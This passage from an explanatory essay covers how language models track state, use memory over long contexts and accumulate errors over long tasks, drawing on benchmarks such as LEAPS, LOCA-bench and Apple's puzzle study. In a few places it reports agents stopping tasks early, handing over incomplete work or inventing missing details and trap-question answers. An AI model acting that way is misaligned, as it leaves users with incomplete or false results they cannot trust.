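A ends up back in position 1. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, A ends up in position 3. The order of the swaps matters, unlike with a light switch, where you only need to count the flips. Counting still helps a little with the five objects. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, each arrangement can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number, so the count rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements.

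Working out the final arrangement is a form of state tracking, which means finding something's current state from its starting state and a series of changes. The obvious method takes one step per swap. A quicker method merges each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, then merges pairs of those, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. The problem is in NC¹ because the number of rounds, or depth, grows this slowly.

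David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is also complete for NC¹, which means that a solution to it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. If circuits of fixed depth could follow any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same, which most theorists think is false. So no single pass of a transformer, however large, should be able to follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects. Circuits of fixed depth can follow any number of swaps among four or fewer objects.

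The same difficulty comes up wherever things trade places. Merrill and colleagues show that it arises in following a chess game from a list of starting and target squares, working out the values of variables in a program, and tracking who holds which coin in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the equivalent result for objects that swap places in a video.

### Writing down each step

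A model that reasons in writing can record the arrangement after each swap. It then has to perform only one swap at a time, which a shallow network can easily do.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved how much difference this makes for arithmetic expressions with brackets. Each result in such an expression feeds into the next calculation, so a long expression is harder than a single multiplication. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't evaluate every such expression in one pass unless its size grows enormously with the length of the problem. With written working, a five-layer transformer of constant size can do it. Feng and colleagues explain this by "effective depth". Because the model reads its own output, the full calculation is about as deep as the written solution is long. (They used a simplified arithmetic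 in which the numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock.)

The amount of writing also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a transformer gains little if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input, with roughly one step per swap, a transformer can track the five objects through any number of swaps. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. That covers most of what people consider practical computation, although Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably require too much computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers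 Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion under a stricter and more realistic assumption about precision. The small transformers they tested also became much better at combining rearrangements when the models wrote out the steps.

This is still the accepted view. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), describes transformers with written reasoning as strictly more powerful than those without it.

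*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers. It used only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, so counting could not help narrow down the answer and a guess had a 1-in-60 chance of being right. Networks that wrote out the result after every step got every answer right, even with 128 rearrangements in a row. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Networks that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

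### Attention over longer lists

Written steps make the text longer, which can create another problem. To write the next item of a sorted list, a model has to pick out the smallest item that it hasn't written yet. Transformers select information by means of attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that give every item in the text a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

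weight of item k = exp(eₖ/θ) / (the sum of exp(eⱼ/θ) over all n items)

Here eₖ is the score of item k, and θ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. No weight is exactly zero, so each extra item takes a little weight away from the right one.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this prevents any sharp choice once there are enough items. If the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds δ, no item can have a weight above exp(δ/θ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of items n grows. They also proved that every transformer with a finite vocabulary has such a limit on the gap.

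How soon this matters depends on the size of the gap. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the average gap was 5.7 when the model read about 4,000 tokens of code. At a temperature of 1, a head with that gap can put at most about 95% of its weight on one item out of 16, 54% on one out of 256 and 7% on one out of 4,000. But the largest gap in the same model was 14.8, and a head with that gap could put more than 99% of its weight on one item out of 4,000. The proof shows that attention must eventually spread out, but it doesn't show that attention fails at the lengths people use.

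Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. They suggest lowering the temperature when the weights are too spread out, which they call an ad hoc remedy. Setting it to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but on long lists that item is sometimes not the largest.

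Spreading attention would be a natural explanation for the items that went missing in SortBench, though neither study tested for it.

### From theorems to working systems

The TC⁰ limit applies only to inputs above a certain length, which depends on the number of layers. In experiments by He and colleagues, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rearrangements without written steps, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. Large language models have dozens of layers, so they should be able to follow a short series of swaps in a single pass.

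In practice they may fail much earlier. He and colleagues gave open Qwen3 models the same problem in words. An object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the model has to name its orientation after a series of rotations. The prompt listed the effect of each rotation on every orientation. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. He and colleagues present this as confirming their theorems, but limited depth can't be the reason, because a two-layer network trained for the task could handle eight rotations. The Qwen3 models had probably never learned to do the task in one pass.

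Written reasoning didn't make the models reliable either. The largest, Qwen3-32B, got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, and beyond eight none of the models got more than 7.5%. In principle, writing down each orientation solves the problem, but the models still had to find the right entry in a long table at every step.

A proof that a network could solve a problem doesn't show that training will find the solution, as the multiplication experiments also showed. A network of fixed depth can solve another of He and colleagues' tracking tasks at any length, but at 128 steps their networks without written reasoning got only a quarter of the answers right. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to combine rearrangements learned a largely separate solution for each sequence length. By contrast, a person who can follow ten swaps can usually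 follow eleven by the same method, just with more effort.

These limits on a single pass don't apply to an agent with a code interpreter. A few lines of Python can apply a million swaps in the right order, and a single built-in command can sort a list without losing any items. If the list is in the prompt, the model still has to copy it into the program, and some of the SortBench models made mistakes when copying. If the list is in a file, the program can read it directly.

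Sorting some lists requires a judgement that ordinary code can't make, such as which of two passages better answers a question. A program can store such a list and ask a model only to compare items. The model's mistakes can then put a passage in the wrong place but can't remove it from the list. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) tests sorting methods of this kind with models including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

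## Memory: what a model keeps and what it loses

People who complain that a language model forgot something may mean any of four things. Suppose an agent manages a furniture shop's stock.

The agent learned to tell a wardrobe from a sideboard in training. That knowledge is stored in its weights, the connection strengths inside the network, which stay the same however long the shop uses the model. This morning's delivery note is in the context window, where the model can read all of it until the session ends or the window fills up. The suppliers' phone numbers are in a file, which lasts as long as the disk does but helps only if the agent opens it. The fourth kind of memory is lasting learning from experience. A human stock manager gets better over a year in ways that she never writes down. The agent may collect notes for a year, but its weights don't change.

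Some mistakes come from using the wrong kind of memory, as when GPT-4.1 apparently drew on its weights and added presidents to the lists in its context window.

### Finding, following and adding up

Some uses of the text in a model's context window are much harder than others. Suppose the agent has the shop's log for the past year. "What was in order 4417?" requires recall, because one line holds the answer. "Which bay are the oak tables in now?" requires state tracking, because the staff have moved things around and the log may record only that they swapped the contents of bays 3 and 9. "How many customers complained about late deliveries?" requires aggregation, which means adding up information spread over the whole text. Overlooking a single line usually doesn't affect recall, but it can put a count off by one or send someone to the wrong bay.

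Early models could hold very little text. As Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, recounts, GPT-2 could read 1,024 tokens, and the limit doubled with each generation up to GPT-4 before jumping to around 100,000, about the length of the first Harry Potter book. Testers then hid one fact in a long text and asked for it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models struggled with facts in the middle of a long text. RULER, a set of tests from 2024, added questions that required following several links or collecting many items, and many models that advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more did badly at that length. Roig (2026) summarises both results in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*

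RULER no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort, 65 RULER questions at each of six lengths. It scored 95% at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens.

### Following changes through half a million tokens

Models that are nearly perfect at finding facts can still lose track of changes. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The researchers, from Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, built 12 sets of problems. Six of them test how well a model learns a pattern from many examples. The other six test state tracking:

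| Task | What the model has to work out | Simple baseline | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Where three balls are after many swaps | Random positions | 26% |
| Coins | How many coins three piles hold after additions, removals and swaps | The starting counts | 62% |
| Order book | How many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price | The quantity and price in the question | 43% |
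| Model development | The next useful command in a project to train AI models | None | 36% |
| Code tracking | Three to five lines of a file after a series of edits | The original lines, which score zero | 30% |
| Edit order | Which two consecutive edits are the wrong way round | A random pair | 29% |

The averages cover all 30 models at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The coins task gives generous partial credit, because an answer off by 40 coins still earns 60%. In an early version, coins were added and removed at the same rate, so a model could score very well by repeating the starting counts. Yen and colleagues then gave each pile its own chance of growing or shrinking.

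The tests at 512,000 tokens covered five commercial models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five scored near the maximum on recall. On cups, coins and the order book, they often did no better than the simple baselines and sometimes did worse; on coins, a model could have done as well by ignoring everything after the first page.

The decline starts much earlier. The researchers combined the scores from the six tasks by putting them on a common scale, where 0 is a task's average and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it.

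| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Simple baselines | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

At 128,000 tokens, the commercial models still scored well above the baselines on average, so they can follow changes to some extent. The comparison with guesswork applies only to three tasks at four times that length.

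### What the conditions allowed

Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking. They set the commercial models to medium reasoning effort and allowed about 16,000 tokens of reasoning for models that reason in writing. These conditions matter more for some tasks than for others.

The cups task has 100 tables with five cups each, and every question is about a single table. If a line such as "On table 58, swap cups 2 and 4" takes a dozen tokens, an input of 512,000 tokens contains about 43,000 swaps, but only about 430 involve the table in question. A model has more than enough tokens to write down those 430. It fails if it misses some of them, or if it tries to write out all 43,000. Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, was copying out swaps one after another when it ran out of tokens.

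The order book is different because nearly every order may matter. If an order takes 20 tokens, the longest log contains about 25,000 orders. That leaves less than one token of writing per order, which is too little for a full written record of the market.

A larger allowance didn't help much, at least for the models on which the researchers varied it. Doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes raised scores, but increasing it to 32,000 added little and occasionally lowered them. These runs used inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and didn't include the commercial models, so they don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would perform with ten times the allowance.

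Written reasoning could even lower a model's score. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 0.97 on the common scale, while the base version, which had only learned to continue text, scored 0.46. At 128,000 tokens, the reasoning version scored −0.93, below the base version's −0.20. Some open models were near the limit of their context windows at that length, so they might not have had room for a long chain of reasoning.

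Two variations on the tasks hint at what goes wrong. When swaps made up 90% of the coin operations instead of 10%, scores at shorter lengths fell by as much as half. That agrees with the theory of state tracking, in which following swaps is harder than keeping a running count. At 128,000 tokens, scores on both versions were about 60%, lower than the score for repeating the starting counts. In the order book task, listing the events backwards usually changed scores by less than three points. A person who followed the market step by step would find the backward version much more awkward, so the models probably don't work through the log in order.

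With a code interpreter, a model could use a short program to track the cups, coins and order book. Yen and colleagues banned code on the grounds that many real tasks are less structured than these, which seems right. Version control software can show the current state of any file, so an agent never has to reconstruct it from a list of edits. But no program can work out the current agreement between two companies from a year of emails, because somebody has to read each message and decide whether it changed anything.

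It is also unclear how far the cups results carry over to such work. Scores on the cups task barely correlated with scores on any other task, while scores on most of the other state-tracking tasks correlated fairly closely with one another. So although the cups task isolates state tracking most cleanly, it is a poor guide to how well a model follows code.

### Adding up what a text contains

Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on questions about business documents. The documents were templates filled with invented facts from a database, so the right answers were known for certain and couldn't have been in any model's training data. Some questions needed only one document, others needed counts, sums or comparisons across many, and a third group were traps that asked about people or details that didn't exist.

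All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so at 128,000 tokens, and 11 at 200,000. Accuracy fell at each step for nearly all of them, and it fell fastest on aggregation. The clearest case is Qwen3 Coder 480B. At 32,000 tokens, it got 93% of both the single-document and the aggregation questions right, so aggregation questions were evidently not too hard for it in themselves. At 200,000 tokens, it still got 82% of the single-document questions right but only 61% of the aggregation questions.

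Models also invented more answers when the texts were longer. The best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens and 3.2% at 128,000. Roig didn't test it at 200,000 tokens, where all 11 models tested did so at least 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's accuracy across all questions was still 86% at 128,000 tokens but fell to 38% at 200,000, which is within the length it officially supports. A model that declines gradually up to some length may therefore decline sharply beyond it.

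Most of these models were behind the commercial leaders when Roig published the results in March 2026, but GPT-5.4, a stronger model, has the same weakness. Sandlund tested it on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark in which a model has to classify many short texts, strung together, before it can answer questions about totals. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000. It had scored 95% on RULER at the same lengths. There were only 30 questions at each length, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between its scores for finding and for adding up is too large to be chance.

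A code interpreter is less help here than with the cups, because it can't decide which of 5,000 customer messages are complaints.

### Agents that fill their own context

An agent's context grows as it works, because every email it opens and every table it downloads goes into the context window. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured the effect of this growth by keeping 15 office tasks the same and enlarging the data around them. In one task, the agent has to collect final exam dates from a university's course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers could add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails without changing the instructions. They defined the size of each version as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything it needed.

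| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% |

The models could use tools and reason in writing. They date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Part of the drop comes from limited context windows. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 130,000, and the test software cut off the oldest text when the total exceeded the window. But window size is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens and still lost almost half its score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

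Forgetting in the ordinary sense explains only some of the failures. One agent read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another ignored an instruction to keep the column names of an existing file. Other agents stopped too early. One had to find all products in a shop that met certain conditions, but it fetched only the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and finished. As the data grew beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising, so agents looked at a smaller and smaller share of the data.

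Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated long logs of a guessing game for *AgentLongBench*. In the game, a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon and learns after each guess which features match. Models then answered questions about the finished log. In one version, the researchers replaced every name and feature with a code, such as "Item_84".

On questions that required combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter logs with the real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero with the codes. Fang and colleagues infer that the models had been relying on what they had learned about Pokémon in training and had kept a poor record of the game itself. An agent in a familiar setting may therefore seem to have a better memory than it does.

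Length alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a question with its answer in one place is easy to answer from a very long text. For the same logs, with the total fixed at 128,000 tokens, the researchers calculated how much a reader had to go through to gather the evidence for a question. GPT-4.1 got 68% right when this was about 540 tokens, 47% at 2,000, 36% at 3,000 and 25% at 11,400. Those are only four points, and the questions differed in other ways too, but they fit the results for recall and aggregation.

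### Summaries, files and programs

Developers have several ways to keep an agent's context short. Zeng and colleagues compared some of them on tasks with 128,000 tokens of data:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40% | 24% | 12% |
| Summarising | 36% | 24% | 13% |
| Memory files | 44% | 31% | 8% |
| Calling tools from a program | 49% | 31% | 24% |

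Each figure comes from 75 runs, so a difference of three points amounts to two runs and means nothing.

When the number of tokens in the context window passes a threshold, the software around the model prompts the model to summarise everything so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. The agent can then carry on almost indefinitely. DeepSeek-V3.2's runs grew to nearly 1.5 million tokens on average, more than ten times its window, but accuracy barely changed. The model has to choose what to keep before later steps show what the task requires, and any detail the summary omits is lost unless the agent can fetch it again.

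Deleting old tool results is cruder but takes less computation. The software removes the emails and tables that the agent fetched earliest and keeps the rest of the conversation. Little is lost if the agent can open the same email again, but the loss is permanent if the source has since changed.

With memory files, the agent writes down what seems important, such as "exam list: 14 of 22 courses done", and reads the file later. Notes stay in the file unless the agent deletes them, but the agent has to write them, get them right and remember that they exist. A wrong note can do more damage than no note, because the agent will rely on it later. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash seem to have benefited from memory files, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with them than without.

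The largest gains came from letting the model write a program that calls the tools. To search 100 products, the agent writes a loop that fetches every page, checks each product against the conditions and returns only the matches, so most of the data never enters the context window. GPT-5.2's runs shrank from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 34% to 40% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49% with Anthropic's own. But the agent loses the chance to notice anything it didn't think to look for. If 30 products have a price of zero because of a data error, an agent that reads the list may notice, but it will miss the error if it uses a program that checks only stock levels.

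### When outside memory does worse

Retrieval is the usual way to give a model access to a text that is too long for its context window. A program cuts the text into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each one. It converts each incoming question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers match most closely, and puts those passages in the context window. This works well for a question like "What is our refund policy?", because the passage with the answer resembles the question.

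Fang and colleagues compared retrieval and three more elaborate memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with simply giving the model the whole log. Every method used the same open model, Qwen3-30B. At most log lengths, the model did better with the whole log than with any of the memory systems. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the logs grew, while plain retrieval held steady at a lower level.

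The researchers give two reasons. First, the logs consisted largely of structured data, which confused software designed to pick facts out of ordinary sentences. Second, and more fundamentally, every answer in the guessing game rules out some candidates, so a player who loses one answer may no longer be able to identify the target. Retrieval fetches only the passages that best match the question, and a summary keeps only those that seem important, so both can leave out answers the player needs.

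It is a hard case for outside memory, and Fang and colleagues used standard settings and a single, fairly small model. Outside memory is much better suited to an agent that needs a customer's address from three years ago. Once a history is longer than the context window, an agent can no longer read all of it at once, however well that would work.

### Splitting a text among model calls

A model that reads 8,000 tokens well and 300,000 badly could read the long text in pieces. Recursive language models, a method from 2025, store the long text as data in a programming environment, outside the main model's window. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and calls copies of itself on short extracts, and each copy returns a short result. Sandlund reports that these systems beat ordinary models at retrieval and aggregation, including on texts too long for the ordinary model's window.

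Sandlund's own system is simpler, with only two tools. One reads a stretch of the text, and the other starts a new copy of the model with a task. No copy has more than 8,000 tokens of context. For counting, each copy splits its stretch in half and passes the halves to new copies until the pieces are small enough to read. The last copies count, and the copies above them add up the results. When the order of events matters, one copy reads the first stretch, works out the state at the end of it and passes that to the next copy, which continues from there.

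The hard part is deciding what each copy should report. One question in the training data asks how many sections of a text contain more sentences with a name than without one. Suppose a section is split across two pieces. The first piece has three sentences with names and one without, and the second has one with and four without. If the copies answered only "yes" and "no", there would be no way to combine their answers. They have to report the tallies, which add up to four with and five without, so the section doesn't count. The copy at the top has to work out that it needs tallies before any copy has read the text.

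Models rarely do this well without training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to use the two tools, it created so many copies of itself that a test of 100 questions used up $300, and it then overcounted. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.5, whose score on LOCA-bench fell from 34% to 27% in Anthropic's standard agent software. The model handed work to copies without giving them the tools they needed, then had to start again and invented some of the missing details.

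Sandlund therefore trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on worked examples of splitting. Its results on OOLONG-synth, next to those of GPT-5.4 reading the whole text, were:

| System | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text | 72% | 60% | 54% | 56% | 48% |
| Small trained model, in pieces | 61% | 54% | 56% | 46% | 47% |

Sandlund claims that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on texts longer than 40,000 tokens. That is a little generous, because the small model was clearly behind at 160,000, although with only 30 questions per length it is hard to tell which is better. The result is still impressive for a much smaller model that processed at most 8,000 tokens at a time and trained on texts of up to 14,000.

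The small model scored 100% at every length on the RULER questions that hide a fact in a long text. But its score on a task that asks for the most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund says the model chose a way of combining the counts that discards information. A copy that reports only the most common words in its piece may leave out a word that is fairly common throughout the text. The model's score on following variables through a text fell from 100% to 64%, because each copy depends on the state it receives from the one before. Splitting the text keeps each reading task short, but it makes the answer depend on a long chain of messages.

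### Can notes replace learning?

None of these methods changes the model's weights. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in 2025 that this is a basic obstacle. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve with practice, and that language models don't do this. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. He also described a coding agent that undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

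Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view in a conversation with Patel in February 2026: broad training, plus what a model can learn from a long context, might be enough for most purposes. He thought lengthening context windows was largely an engineering problem. Yen and colleagues also treat the context window as a route to continual learning, where the model takes in new material about a user or task as it works. Sandlund expects developers to train models to manage their own context, as they have trained them to do many other things.

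In the six tasks that make up the pattern-learning half of LEAPS, the model reads many examples and has to predict the next one. It might predict a chess player's move from the player's past games, a reviewer's ranking of new papers from earlier rankings, or a market movement from previous data. A longer input contains more examples, so a model that learned from experience in the way Amodei hopes should do better on longer inputs.

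Some models improved with more examples, up to a point. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0.68 on the common scale at 8,000 tokens to 1.00 at 32,000, then slipped to 0.93 at 128,000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher throughout but fell from 1.59 to 1.24. Most of the 30 models made little use of the additional examples. On the two market tasks, where a random guess is right 20% of the time, the average score was 23%, though markets are hard for anyone to predict. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the data and did not use the rest of a 128,000-token input.

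So models do learn within the context window, often from fewer examples than they would need in training, but they don't yet keep improving as they get more examples. That supports Patel's description of current models. It doesn't settle whether the problem is fundamental, because the better models made more use of the examples than the weaker ones, and Yen and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly caused by how developers train models after the first stage.

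Developers can also make learning last by training the next version on records of what agents did, though this is slower. A new set of weights can pass on a year's experience to thousands of copies overnight, which no human employee can do for colleagues. But this works best for experience that many users share. It helps much less with the furniture shop, whose agent needs to learn that one supplier always delivers late, though a line in a file would be enough for that. Patel's objection is about skills that nobody manages to write down, and the two sides mainly disagree about how much of ordinary work depends on them.

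## How errors add up over a long task

An agent that keeps a shop's stock records may have to make 300 entries in a row, calculating each total from the one before. If it gets each entry right 99% of the time and nobody fixes its mistakes, it has about a 5% chance of ending with the right figures. The premise that small mistakes ruin long tasks rests mainly on this kind of calculation.

### The basic calculation

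The share of single steps that a model does correctly, given the state before each step, is its step accuracy, p. If every step succeeds with probability p, two steps in a row succeed with probability p × p, and n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The horizon length is the number of steps a model completes without error at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and solving for n gives

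n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The same method works for stricter success rates:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that short tests understate progress. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single questions, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. But the formula doesn't show how hard the next improvement will be. If Bouchard is right that each additional nine takes exponentially more training data, long horizons will require very large amounts of it.

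Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the pessimistic version in March 2023 with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and reads its own output as it goes. LeCun treated each token as a step where the answer might go wrong. By this reasoning, a 1,000-token answer with 99.9% accuracy per token would have a 37% chance of being right.

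Models that reason in writing now produce many thousands of tokens for one long multiplication and often get it right. It is much more likely that most wrong tokens do no lasting damage than that the models almost never write one, since a model can write a bad line, notice the problem and try again.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened on the other steps, and that nothing ever corrects an error. Real models may not meet these assumptions.

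If the first assumption fails, the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose every step is wrong in one run out of ten and right in the other nine. Step accuracy is 90%, so the formula gives a 100-step task a 0.003% chance of success, but the true figure is 90%. If errors become more frequent as a run goes on, the formula will overestimate the chance of success when it uses step accuracy measured at the beginning.

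Relaxing the second assumption always helps. If an agent with 99% step accuracy catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that models break down on long tasks comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write out every move without running code. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the moves.

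On easy puzzles, models that reasoned in writing did no better than versions of the same models that didn't, and sometimes did worse. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger problems.

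The sudden drop on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if the error rate is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. At a step accuracy of 99%, a model would solve six disks (63 moves) 53% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time and ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is as accurate on the last move as on the first. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less.

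Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure in the prompt, and it hardly helped. They took this as a sign of a deeper weakness in following exact steps. Sinha and colleagues think the models already had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. If so, the failure was in execution, meaning carrying out steps already decided, and telling a model the plan again wouldn't fix it.

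### The replies to Apple

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It makes several objections, some much stronger than others.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the list for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while the list for 13 needs about 82,000 and doesn't. The first version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because Lawsen assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again at every move. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the figures and acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks. Nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens, so the hard limit can't explain those failures.

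Lawsen suggests instead that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's repeat of the test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may well account for some of the failures, but Lawsen doesn't count how many. A model that describes the pattern and stops has shown that it understands the puzzle, but it hasn't provided the full list for anyone who needs all 511 moves.

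Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that an agent with a code interpreter would solve the puzzle. It is only weak evidence that the models can reason, because many textbooks include such programs.

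His strongest objection is to another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with that boat for six or more pairs, so the models scored zero on those versions. The team later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs.

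*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test using only solvable versions. Models solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because a boat for four lets two pairs cross and one pair bring it back, and repeating this gets any number of pairs across. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but the rest just repeat the first two. With four or five pairs and a boat for three, the solution is much shorter, but a solver has to search for it.

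The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen similarly compares the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move, with Blocks World, where a solver stacks blocks and has many moves to choose from. A model may make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail after a few in Blocks World. The Apple prompt also called for the shortest solution to Blocks World, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the simulator accepted either.

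Together, the replies invalidate the River Crossing results for six or more pairs and show that the Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of planning, but they don't account for the errors that models made when they did write out the moves.

### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires no planning. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total falls to −39.

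The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the simple formula, a 15-turn horizon means a step accuracy of about 95.5%. This is lower than the model's accuracy on the first turn, so it must have got worse as it went along.

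On their own, the models could look up values almost perfectly for many turns and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues infer that the models have trouble maintaining the total while doing something else.

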